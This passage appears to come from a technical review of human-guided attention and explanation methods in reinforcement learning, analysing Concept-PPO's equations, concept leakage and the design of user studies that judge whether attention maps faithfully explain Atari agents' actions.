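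Attention-Align also supervises a module that the agent's features pass through. It failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that predicting the human boxes conflicted with seeking reward, and that this kind of loss may not suit reinforcement learning, which is less stable than supervised learning. They didn't test that explanation. They also took the ψ of 0.1 from earlier work, so a smaller value might have worked better.

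A separate gaze head has the weakest connection to the action. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) trains one network to predict both the demonstrator's actions and their gaze. The gaze loss changes the gaze head and any layers the two predictions share. Suppose the shared layers produce 64 features, the gaze head uses eight of them, and the action head gives those eight a weight of zero. The gaze predictions could then be perfect, and removing the gaze head would not change any action. Ex-AGIL has no shared layers. Its explanation loss never changes the policy's parameters, and it affects the actions only because the policy receives an image masked with the predicted boxes.

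A side head often helps, because learning to predict gaze can give the shared layers better features. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several methods on Atari games with an added on-screen indicator of the previous action. The average improvement over plain imitation was 12.8% for the gaze-head method, 0.8% for the coverage loss and 27.1% for GABRIL. Evidently, where the loss is applied doesn't alone determine how much it helps.

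### Other uses of a human map

An agent trained with GABRIL, the coverage loss or the loss in *GazeAct* doesn't need the guide when it plays and gets the same inputs as an unsupervised agent. Some other methods put the human map into the agent's input or its computation, and most of these need a guide for every new frame.

*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an imitation learning method for Atari, multiplies each frame by a predicted gaze heatmap, which darkens everything except the places where a player would probably look. One stack of convolutional layers processes the masked frame, another processes the original, and the network averages their outputs. The gaze predictor has to keep running when the agent plays, because real gaze isn't available then. The researchers also prefer predicted gaze during training, because a person's attention can cover several objects while the recorded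 gaze is a single noisy point. When Saran and colleagues fed the original frame to both stacks, without gaze, the network still beat the single-stack version, so part of AGIL's advantage over plain imitation comes from its larger network.

Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the dropout probability depend on gaze in a network that learned to steer a simulated car. They rescaled the gaze map to give each location a probability of being kept. With their preferred maximum dropout of 0.7, this probability ran from 0.3, where the gaze map was zero, to 1 at its peak. For each location, the program drew a random number between 0 and 1 and zeroed the features there if the number exceeded the location's probability of being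 kept.

Ordinary dropout is switched off after training, but here that would remove gaze information the network depends on. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the features by the keep probabilities when the car drives, which in effect applies a soft mask. The steering error was only 0.08 degrees higher on average than with repeated passes with random dropout. The car needs a predicted gaze map for every frame.

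*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted gaze to adjust the probabilities of logical statements about the game. One network estimates the probability that a statement such as "the player is close to the enemy" is true. The method then multiplies that probability by a score for how much of the predicted gaze falls on the objects involved. If the player's box contains 40% of the gaze and the enemy's 20%, the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.47. Because the score never exceeds 1, the multiplication can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, although the paper describes gaze on an object as raising it. This method also predicts gaze during play.

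*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık) uses the human map before reinforcement learning starts. For each of four simulated robot tasks, one person clicked on the important pixels in 30 images, which took up to a minute per image. A predictor trained on these clicks supplied maps for a large set of unlabelled images. The researchers split each image and its map into 128 patches in total, showed an encoder 32 of them and trained it, together with two decoders, to reconstruct the missing ones. They then froze the encoder and trained the policy on its output. Since the encoder no longer changes, the reward can't undo what the encoder learned from the maps, and no explanation loss competes with the reward.

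In *ViSaRL*, the agent can use saliency maps during the task but doesn't need them. Pretraining on images alone gave an average success rate of 47%, adding the maps during pretraining raised it to 57%, and also supplying predicted maps during the task raised it to 65%. The exact gains are uncertain because each method had three training runs and results varied widely between them. Liang and colleagues also tried multiplying the image by the map but, unlike AGIL, didn't keep the original image alongside the result. With a convolutional encoder, this gave a success rate of 35%, compared with 45% for the plain image.

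EXPAND, the method that Guan and colleagues propose for reinforcement learning, blurs whatever the trainer left outside the boxes. With M equal to 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and G(x) for a blurred copy of the frame x, the altered frame is

$$\tilde{x} = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot G(x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The formula printed in the paper has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the relevant objects, but the text makes the intention clear.) The trainer also marks the agent's actions as good or bad, and the agent learns from these marks on both the original and the blurred frames. An additional loss penalises any change in the Q-values:

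$$L_I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left|Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde{s}_i,a)\right|$$

Here n is the number of blurred versions and |A| is the number of actions. Suppose the only actions are "up" and "down". If blurring the background changes Q from 0.80 to 0.60 for "up" and from 0.20 to 0.30 for "down", the loss is 0.15. The agent does not need the boxes when it plays.

EXPAND's loss compares the outputs used to select the action, so its gradient reaches every layer of the Q-network, and changing only a side branch can't reduce it. The loss doesn't produce an attention map to show people. Its effect depends on what the boxes contain. On Pong, the program that stood in for the human trainer drew boxes around the ball and both paddles, so the loss didn't discourage the agent from inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

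## Concept-PPO step by step

Concept-PPO applies the explanation loss to attention weights that lead almost directly to the action. Ji and colleagues replaced PPO's actor, which outputs the action probabilities, with a module they call the spatial concept transformer. Only a linear step and an average separate its last attention weights from the action scores, so no other branch of the network can bypass the weights. Ji and colleagues argue that this makes the weights faithful. This argument is about the step from the weights to the action and doesn't show what information the weights carry.

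### From pixels to an action

Take the Pong frame with the ball slightly above the agent's green paddle. The first convolutional layers use 3×3 filters and keep the image at full size. The last one turns each 10×10 patch into a vector. After one more linear transformation, the same for every patch, the frame has become 336 vectors of 128 numbers each. Smaller patches would locate objects more precisely, but 5×5 patches would mean 1,344 vectors and 16 times as many attention weights between pairs of patches. (The paper describes the input as a sequence of frames but defines the encoder for a single colour image, so the equations don't show how the agent could tell which way the ball is moving.)

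A masking module then compares every patch with every other by self-attention:

$$A^{\Pi}_{p,p'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{p'}\left(\frac{Q_p \cdot K_{p'}}{\sqrt{d_m}}\right) \tag{1}$$

Here p and p′ are patches, Q and K are their queries and keys, and d_m is the length of the vectors, 128. Each row of this 336×336 table sums to one. Averaging the rows gives one mask value per patch:

$$m_{p'} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{p=1}^{n_p} A^{\Pi}_{p,p'} \tag{2}$$

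where n_p is the number of patches. Ji and colleagues interpret a mask value near 1 as a sign that the agent considers the patch, and a value near 0 as a sign that it doesn't. The module also computes a new vector Z_p for each patch from the value vectors V and a learned matrix O, and multiplies it by the patch's mask value:

$$Z = A^{\Pi} V^{\Pi} O^{\Pi} \tag{3}$$

$$\tilde{Z}_p = m_p Z_p \tag{4}$$

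(The printed size of O gives each patch 336 numbers where the next step needs 128, which is presumably a misprint.)

The next module assigns concepts. Player, Ball and Opponent each have a learned vector that supplies a key and a value, and the masked patch vectors serve as queries:

$$A_{p,c} = \mathrm{softmax}_{c}\left(\frac{\tilde{Z}_p \cdot K_c}{\sqrt{d_m}}\right) \tag{5}$$

This softmax runs over the concepts, so each patch's three weights sum to one. If the scores for the ball's patch are 0, 4 and 0, its weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. Users see the 336×3 matrix of weights as an overlay on the screen, with a colour for each concept.

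To choose an action, the network multiplies the weights by the concepts' value vectors and an output matrix, then averages over the patches:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{p=1}^{n_p} [A V O]_{p,i} \tag{6}$$

A softmax turns the scores ℓ_i into action probabilities. Since everything between the concept weights and these scores is linear, the average can move inside the sum:

$$\Pr(i \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\sum_{c} \gamma_c(x)\,\beta_{c,i}\right), \qquad \gamma_c(x) = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{p} A_{p,c} \tag{7}$$

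The number γ_c(x) is the average attention to concept c in frame x, and β_{c,i} measures how strongly concept c favours action i. After training, the β values are the same for every frame, so the frame affects the action only through the averages. Pong has three averages, which sum to one, so two numbers determine the policy for a frame.

Here is an invented example, leaving the fire button aside:

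| | Average attention | Up | Down | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability | | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

In this example the Ball concept always favours moving up, wherever the ball is. The agent can move down only if the averages change.

### The two-part loss

For each frame, the pretrained attention guider supplies the matrix of concept labels, G, and the mask labels, g. The explanation loss has a part for each:

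$$L_{expl} = \sum_p (m_p - g_p)^2 + \lambda \sum_{p \in U}\sum_c (A_{p,c} - G_{p,c})^2 \tag{8}$$

where U is the set of unmasked patches. It enters the total objective as before:

$$L = L_{rl} + \psi L_{expl} \tag{9}$$

The parameter λ sets the importance of naming the objects correctly relative to finding them. At λ = 0, only the mask is supervised, and the vector called "Ball" could represent anything that helps the score. The explanation weight ψ multiplies both parts, so the concept part has weight ψλ. Doubling ψ and halving λ would double the mask's weight and leave the concepts' weight unchanged. Ji and colleagues report no values for λ or ψ and no experiments that vary them, so readers can't tell from the paper how strongly the guide influenced their agents.

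The concept transformer of Rigotti and colleagues penalises errors over the whole attention map, but Ji and colleagues leave the masked patches out of the concept part of the loss so that errors on the background don't outweigh those on the few patches that matter. There is another reason to leave them out, which they don't mention. A background patch has the label (0, 0, 0), but the softmax makes its weights sum to one, so the closest they can get is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with a squared error of 1/3. In the Pong frame, 331 background patches would add at least 110 to the loss however well the network learned, while the five labelled patches can add at most 10.

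Because masked patches are excluded, their concept weights can also change without any penalty from this part of the loss. Mask values are continuous, so the loss needs a rule for which patches count as unmasked, but the paper doesn't give one. If the rule uses the agent's own mask, the network can avoid the concept penalty on a patch by masking it, though this increases the first part of the loss.

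### The argument for faithfulness

Ji and colleagues state two propositions about this design without proof. According to Proposition 1, as a patch's mask value approaches 0, its attention weight for every concept does too, so irrelevant patches no longer affect the decision. According to Proposition 2, if the average γ_c falls while the other averages stay the same, the policy can't get closer, in KL divergence, to the one that concept c alone would produce. They conclude that γ_c faithfully reflects how much concept c contributes to the action.

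The linear readout comes from Rigotti and colleagues, who proved the more modest result that setting γ_c to zero always lowers the probability of the output that concept c most favours, provided no other output ties with it. In the table above, removing the Ball term cuts the probability of "up" from 0.47 to 0.25. Hong and colleagues claim the same guarantee for their classifier, but their network computes new concept vectors for each image, so β changes as well, and the averages no longer account for every difference between two images.

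A small example with two concepts and two actions shows that Proposition 2 is false as printed. Let β be (1, 0) for the first concept and (5, 0) for the second, and let both averages be 0.5. The action scores are then (3, 0). The first concept alone would give the first action a probability of 0.73, but the combined policy gives it 0.95, and the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.273. Lowering the first average to 0.1 reduces the scores to (2.6, 0) and the divergence to 0.189. The combined policy has moved closer to that of the first concept, even though this concept now has less weight. This happens because the second concept favours the same action much more strongly, so the combined policy already gave that action a higher probability than the first concept alone would.

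The example depends on lowering one average without raising another, which can't happen inside the network because the averages sum to one. If the other concepts take up the lost weight in proportion to their shares, the proposition holds. The scores then move away from β_c in a straight line, and the KL divergence, which is convex in the scores and smallest at β_c, can't decrease along that line. In the example, changing the averages from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) raises the divergence from 0.27 to 0.66.

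So the readout makes the link between the averages and the action transparent. But a faithful explanation of the agent's play in Pong also requires the average for Ball to reflect the information about the ball that the agent uses, and neither proposition covers this.

### The mask can't reach its target

Ji and colleagues do not discuss the following problems. They follow from the printed equations, and the code behind the experiments may differ.

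Each row of the self-attention table sums to one, so the mask, which is the average of the rows, also sums to one. Its target is 1 for every patch that contains a concept. If there are K such patches, the best the network can do is to give each a mask value of 1/K and the background nothing. The mask part of the loss is then

$$K\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \frac{(K-1)^2}{K}$$

and it can't go any lower. The Pong frame has five labelled patches, so the minimum is 3.2. A completely uniform mask, which tells the network nothing about where to look, has a loss of 4.97. Perfect learning would remove only about a third of that.

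The minimum by itself does little harm, since the loss still falls as the mask concentrates on the right patches. But it makes the mask values harder to interpret. In a frame with ten labelled patches, their values can't average more than 0.1, so a low value may just mean that many objects are on the screen. The multiplication in equation 4 also shrinks the vectors of relevant patches. For the ball's patch to reach a score of 4 with a mask value of 0.2, its score before masking has to be 20. Dividing the target by K would remove the mismatch, as would using a mask whose values don't have to sum to one, like the one Itaya and colleagues used.

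A low mask value also doesn't keep a patch's contents out of the computation. Because m_p is an average over 336 rows, a patch with a mask value of 0.001 can still have a weight of 0.336 in one row. If that row is the one for the ball's position, the vector there gets about a third of its content from that patch.

### Masked patches still contribute

Proposition 1 conflicts with equation 5. If a patch's mask value is exactly 0, its query is a vector of zeros, and its dot product with every key is 0. The softmax of these equal scores gives each of the n_c concepts a weight of 1/n_c, so with three concepts the weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), not (0, 0, 0). If the code adds a constant to the queries, the weights may differ from each other, but they still sum to one.

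Part of what Proposition 1 was meant to secure survives. A fully masked patch has the same concept weights whatever its pixels show, so it tells the action layer nothing about its own contents. But equation 6 averages over all the patches, including these. Suppose 10 of the 336 patches are unmasked. The other 326 contribute 326/3 to each concept's total, and the unmasked ones contribute between 0 and 10. Every average must therefore lie between

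$$\frac{326/3}{336} \approx 0.323 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{326/3+10}{336} \approx 0.353$$

The averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier table are therefore impossible with so many masked patches. If the weights match the labels on the five labelled patches of the Pong frame, the averages are 0.334 for Player, 0.331 for Ball and 0.334 for Opponent. With the β values from the table, the probability of moving up is 0.367. Erasing the ball from the screen changes that probability to 0.366.

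Larger β values can make up for this. The entries of 2 in the table would have to grow to 672 for the ball's disappearance to change the gap between the scores for "up" and "down" by 2. Training might well produce such values, but an agent that starts with small values hardly reacts to the objects on the screen at first, which could slow its learning. Very large β values also amplify tiny variations in the averages.

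### Counting objects without locating them

If training succeeds completely and the concept weights match the labels, each average depends only on how many patches contain the concept, and Equation 6 discards their positions.

In the Pong frame, the ball is in patch row 9 and the green paddle covers rows 10 and 11, so the agent should move up. If the ball were directly below, in row 12, the agent should move down. But the frame would still have one Ball patch and two Player patches, so all the averages and action probabilities would be the same. (A ball on the border between two patches counts twice, which reveals where it lies relative to the grid but not whether it is above the paddle.) These two frames violate the requirement in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* that states with the same concept representation share the same best action.

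Counting can help in some games. In Space Invaders, the agent can use it to estimate how many aliens are left, but not to decide which way to dodge a laser.

An agent whose attention matched the labels exactly should therefore play Pong badly, but Concept-PPO averaged 20.2 points out of a possible 21. Information about position must have affected the agent's actions, either because its attention departed from the labels or because the code computes something that the equations don't show.

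Departures alone wouldn't be enough under the printed equations. Image transformers usually add a position encoding to each patch vector, but Ji and colleagues don't mention one. Without it, shuffling the 336 vectors after the encoder would only shuffle the rows of every later table, leaving the averages unchanged. The convolutional layers can detect the edge of the screen because they pad the image there, but each 3×3 layer extends the padding's influence by only one pixel. A ball in the middle of the screen would therefore produce nearly the same vector one patch higher or lower. The implementation probably includes a position encoding or a different readout.

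A position code lets the concept weights vary with position, but weights that match the labels exactly would still give only counts. Lowering the explanation loss would then conflict with raising the game score, and a high enough ψ would lower the return. A readout that preserves the position each weight comes from would avoid this conflict.

### Information in small departures

With a position code, the network could play well while its map looked almost perfect. Suppose each of the 331 background patches shifts 0.003 of its weight from Opponent to Ball whenever the ball is above the paddle. A weight of 0.336 looks the same as 0.333 on the overlay, but together the shifts change the averages about as much as one patch switching entirely from Opponent to Ball. The concept part of the loss doesn't penalise this because it ignores masked patches, and the mask part penalises it only slightly.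 A mask value of 0.0001 on every background patch raises the mask part's minimum from 3.20 to 3.25, and the weights can still shift if the vectors are large enough.

Labelled patches can carry such signals too. If the ball's weights are (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) instead of (0, 1, 0), the squared error is only 0.015. The penalty grows with the square of a departure, while the effect on the action scores grows in proportion to it. If the network halves its departures and doubles β, the penalty falls to a quarter and the signal stays as strong, though the network would have to offset the doubled effect of the counts. The departures can therefore still decide the action when the explanation loss is small.

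Nobody has reported this behaviour in Concept-PPO, but researchers have found something similar, called concept leakage, in image classifiers that predict concepts first and then use them to predict a label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true labels were always 0 and gave no information about the remaining digits. A second network could still tell odd from even digits using only the two scores, with 69% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed a lot about its shape.

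In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used a task whose answer depended on three independent concepts, but gave the network labels for only two. They trained the concepts and the final prediction together, as in Concept-PPO. The network reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the two true labels reached 0.875. The first network had evidently encoded information about the missing concept in the other two.

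Position is the missing concept in Pong. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a network learns concepts for an object's shape and size and then has to predict a label that depends only on the object's position. If it does better than chance, the shape and size concepts must also encode position.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained with a low weight on the concept loss perform better on the task but learn the concepts poorly and leak more. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, raising ψ in Concept-PPO would reduce leakage in the map but lower the return on games where position matters.

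Leakage isn't necessarily a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it, task leakage, as

$$I(\hat{C}_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The learned representation Ĉ_i of a concept then reveals more about the answer Y than the true label C_i does. He argues that concept sets in practice are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without any leakage would then be inaccurate. Even such a model couldn't fully explain the right answer, since its concepts don't determine it. What matters to him is whether the model still responds sensibly when a person corrects its concepts.

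This defence would support Concept-PPO's return more than its explanations. Replacing the agent's concept weights with perfectly correct labels would remove any position information carried by the weights' departures from those labels. By the argument above, the agent should then play Pong much worse, even though its map would be more accurate. Users who had trusted the overlay would have missed what the agent relied on.

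*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because a good score doesn't rule it out. The paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the learned concepts and another on the true labels. For Concept-PPO, both classifiers could predict whether the ball is above or below the paddle, one from the three averages and the other from the patch counts. If only the first succeeds, the averages' departures from the counts contain information about the ball's position.

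Other designs use positions explicitly when choosing actions. The agents of Delfosse and colleagues choose actions based on relations between objects, which they compute from properties such as position. Concept-PPO could also keep its linear readout but give every patch its own β instead of averaging. For example, the score for "up" could add the height of the ball's patch and subtract the average height of the paddle's patches. Counting rows from the bottom of the screen, the ball in the original frame is at height 11 and the paddle at 9.5, which gives 1.5 in favour of moving up. Moving the ball down to height 8 gives −1.5. Exact labels would then be enough to choose the right direction in both frames.

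## How the match with human judgement is measured

A map's match with human judgement can mean its agreement with the guide used to supervise it or its agreement with people. When the guide is recorded gaze, scores such as AUC can measure how well the map agrees with it. Ji and colleagues don't report how closely Concept-PPO's maps match the labels that supervised them, but they did ask people about the maps. Such user studies are still uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

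### The Concept-PPO user study

Ji and colleagues recruited 30 native English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The participants watched videos of Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone with explanations from four methods. Two were saliency maps, one computed from gradients and the other by blurring spots on the screen. The third came from *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an agent that learns where to look without human guidance. The agent has four attention heads, each with its own map. The fourth method was Concept-PPO.

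| Question | Subject | What participants had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | The game | Which concepts are most important while playing |
| Q2 | Saliency maps, Concept-PPO | Where the agent is focusing, with "random and meaningless regions" as an option |
| Q3 | Each attention head | Which concept the head is focusing on, or "hard to tell" |
| Q4 | Concept-PPO | Which of the intended concepts have the right colour |
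| Q5 | All four methods | Which explanation best meets two criteria |

In Q5, participants chose an explanation based on whether it focused on regions they considered reasonable and related those regions to the predefined concepts. More than 70% chose Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% in BattleZone. In Q4, an average of about 82% agreed that a concept had the right colour. Agreement ranged from 55% for the command ship in Space Invaders to 93% for the ball in Pong and the radar in BattleZone.

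The percentages fit 28, 29 or 30 answers, depending on the question. One participant therefore changes a result by more than three percentage points.

### Attention intersection over union

Ji and colleagues compare the answers to Q1 and Q2 with a measure called attention intersection over union (A-IoU). Let H be the set of concepts that more than 50% of participants named as important, and R the set that more than 50% saw the agent focusing on. Then

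$$\text{A-IoU} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R \cup H|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In Space Invaders, H consists of Alien, Laser, Shield and Player. For perturbation saliency, R consists of Laser, Player and Score Board. The sets share two concepts out of five, so the A-IoU is 0.4. The same calculation for the other cases gives these scores:

| Game | Gradient saliency | Perturbation saliency | Concept-PPO | Annotators' labels |
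|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| BattleZone | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the score a map would get if it showed exactly the concepts the annotators marked and viewers recognised all of them.

In Pong, gradient saliency and Concept-PPO get the same score, although 46% of participants thought gradient saliency was focusing on the score board and only 7% thought so of Concept-PPO. Both figures count the same in the measure because they are below 50%. If two more of the 28 participants had picked the score board for gradient saliency, its score would have dropped to 0.75.

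The threshold matters more in BattleZone. Exactly half of the participants named Player as important, and exactly half saw perturbation saliency focusing on Radar, so neither counts under the paper's rule. If the rule were "at least 50%", perturbation saliency and Concept-PPO would both score 0.5.

One way to avoid the threshold is to average the difference between each concept's Q1 and Q2 percentages over all concepts. A smaller average means a closer match. For Concept-PPO, the average difference is 8 percentage points in Pong, 4 in Space Invaders and 23 in BattleZone. For perturbation saliency it is 18, 24 and 33, and for gradient saliency 20, 18 and 30. Concept-PPO is still the closest in every game, so its lead does not depend on the threshold. But the ranking of the two saliency maps in Pong is reversed.

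Ji and colleagues defined R differently for the attention-augmented agent, as the union of each head's most popular region, because no head had a concept that more than half of the participants chose. The percentages for each head add up to 100, so participants evidently gave one answer per head, whereas Q2 let them choose several. Ji and colleagues describe the agent's alignment as poor, but in Pong this depends on how one treats the answer "hard to tell". If that answer is ignored, the four heads' top concepts are Opponent, Player, Opponent and Ball, and the A-IoU is 1. If the heads for which "hard to tell" was the most popular answer are excluded instead, only Opponent remains and the A-IoU is 0.33. In Space Invaders the agent scores 0.75 either way, the same as gradient saliency, and in BattleZone it scores 0.

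### Where annotators and players disagree

Concept-PPO's lowest score comes from a disagreement between two groups of people. These are the BattleZone answers, in percent:

| Concept | Annotators marked it | Players named it | Gradient saliency | Perturbation saliency | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Yes | 85.7 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 76.7 |
| Cross Hair | No | 75.0 | 27.6 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
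| Radar | Yes | 67.9 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| Player | No | 50.0 | 34.5 | 63.3 | 16.7 |
| Score Board | No | 17.9 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Three quarters of the participants named the cross hair as important, but only 20% saw the agent focusing on it. The annotators had not marked it, and the agent followed their labels. An agent that had learned those labels perfectly would also score 0.67, so more training on them could not have raised the score.

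Both groups could be right. A person needs the cross hair to aim, but it stays in the middle of the screen, so a network could learn where its shots go without attending to it. The groups also had different tasks, since the annotators marked what the agent should consider and the Q1 respondents judged what matters to someone playing the game.

The annotators and participants also disagreed about Space Invaders, though the score does not show it. The annotators marked the command ship as critical, but only 46% of participants named it. A map that clearly showed all the annotators' concepts would score 0.8. Concept-PPO scored 1 because only 46% of viewers saw it focusing on the ship. Its score was higher either because the agent had not fully learned to attend to the ship or because viewers failed to notice that it had.

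In Pong, 57% of participants named the opponent, whose paddle is the confounder in that game. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle therefore loses no A-IoU as long as its map shows that paddle. If training stopped the agent from relying on it and the map showed only the ball and the agent's own paddle, its A-IoU would fall to 0.67.

### What the study's design favoured

Before participants judged Concept-PPO, they learned which concepts it was supposed to focus on and which colour stood for each. They got no such help with the saliency maps. Someone unsure what Concept-PPO was doing could answer Q2 by repeating the concepts from the briefing. Participants did not simply do this, or the command ship would have scored far above 46%. But the briefing may still have raised the other figures, and the study had no group that judged Concept-PPO's map without it.

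Q5 also favoured Concept-PPO. Its second criterion is whether the explanation relates regions to predefined concepts, and Ji and colleagues themselves point out that the other three methods can't do this. The result shows that people liked having the objects named, but the other methods had little chance of winning on this question.

The researchers copied the attention-augmented agent's explanations from that project's website, so participants compared agents with different training as well as different kinds of explanation. The choice of material can matter a lot for this agent. The website of a rival method, *pay attention to windows*, shows some games in which the agent's maps are readable and others in which it plays well but its maps aren't readable.

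The most serious gap is that the study never asked participants what the agent would do. If the researchers had laid the attention guider's output over videos of an ordinary PPO agent, the overlay would have had nothing to do with how that agent chose its actions. It would still have marked the right objects in the right colours, and participants would probably have given it the same high ratings on Q2, Q4 and Q5. The study therefore measures how well the map matches human judgement, but not whether it helps anyone understand the agent.

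### Asking people to predict

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation instead of asking their opinion of it. In next-action prediction, participants see a state and an explanation and predict the agent's next action. Their answers are easy to check, but some actions are easy to guess without an explanation. In goal prediction, researchers train several agents on different rewards and ask participants which goal an agent is pursuing.

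Towers and colleagues ran a goal-prediction study with 100 participants, using the Atari game Ms. Pacman. They trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose its lives quickly. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, picking the agent's goal from the four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

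| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the description of the next action in words almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were barely more accurate than guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it produced the second-best accuracy. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers they gave using the map, but only 24% of those 188 were right.

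This is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it looks, because the map explained the next action, and a still picture of what influences one move may reveal little about a long-term goal. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions confused some participants, that they asked only four questions per explanation, and that the main part of the survey had no attention checks. The mismatch between ratings and accuracy is more relevant to Concept-PPO, since Q5 is also a rating.

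*HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, found a similar mismatch. Its 20 participants each compared hierarchical and flat explanations in four video clips, and they chose the hierarchical ones in 45 of 80 judgements. But neither style made them significantly better at predicting the robot's decisions than no explanation. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

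Other explanations do help people predict. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Those who read the new method's explanations were right significantly more often than people who had no explanation or one from either of two simpler methods. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who read explanations by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of which tasks a team of agents would do. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline, and predicted more accurately with the new method and rated it higher. Ratings and predictions can therefore agree, but researchers have to measure both to know whether they do.

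*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) asked eight experienced strategy game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a simple strategy game. The players answered all eight questions correctly with cause-and-effect diagrams, and four of eight with scores for how much each feature contributed to the decision, which are closer to a saliency map. The paper calls this evidence exploratory. The conditions also differed in that only the one with scores let players look back at earlier states.

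A prediction test also has to use the actions of the agent being explained. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), 50 participants inferred actions in Ms. Pacman, but the actions were those of a decision tree that imitates the original deep network. The tree applies thresholds to 16 unnamed numbers, so participants could find the right action by following its branches, without understanding the game or the network.

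### A fairer study

None of these experiments tested a supervised attention map. A fairer comparison would compute the saliency maps on the Concept-PPO agent itself, so that participants judge different explanations of the same play. They would get the same list of concepts for every method and would learn the colour key only after answering Q2. The attention-augmented agent can't use the same network, but the researchers could train it on the same games for the same number of steps and choose its clips by the same rule.

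To measure the match with human judgement, researchers could ask a separate group of players what is important before anyone sees an explanation. They could then compare each viewer's answers with the players' percentages, without a cut-off at 50%, and report the uncertainty of the result. With 28 answers, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of almost 19 percentage points, so it is unclear which side of the cut-off the opponent in Pong and the command ship in Space Invaders belong on.

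In the prediction test, participants would watch a clip until it stops and then choose the agent's next action. One group would see no explanation, because in Pong people can often predict the action from the ball's position alone. A second group would see the guider's labels laid over the same clip, and a third would see the agent's own map. If the second group did as well as the third, the third group would have learned nothing specific to the agent from its map.

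This is a real possibility for Concept-PPO, because a map that matches the guide perfectly depends only on the frame and would look the same for every agent. It would mark objects that the viewer can already see. The map could help the viewer predict this particular agent only where it differs from the guide, and the explanation loss penalises those differences.

The clips should therefore include moments when the agent does something a person would not expect. Pong with the opponent's paddle frozen is a good candidate, since earlier tests found that agents play worse in that version. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking which change to a state would make the agent choose differently. In Pong, participants could judge whether lowering the ball or the opponent's paddle would change the agent's move, and the researchers could check the answer by running the network on both altered frames.

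Such a study would need more than 30 people. With one question per person, detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct takes about 150 participants in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

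## Whether a human-like map makes a human-like decision

When an agent's map marks the objects that people consider important, it is tempting to conclude that the agent decides for human reasons. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The guide marks what a competent person uses to choose an action.
2. Training makes the agent's map match the guide in the states the agent visits.
3. The map determines the action.
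4. Therefore, the agent's decisions rest on what people would use.

Premise 3 could mean that changing the map changes the action or, more strongly, that nothing outside the regions the map marks affects the action. The conclusion follows only from the stronger reading. According to the printed equations for Concept-PPO, the concept weights determine the action, but those weights can carry information from anywhere on the screen.

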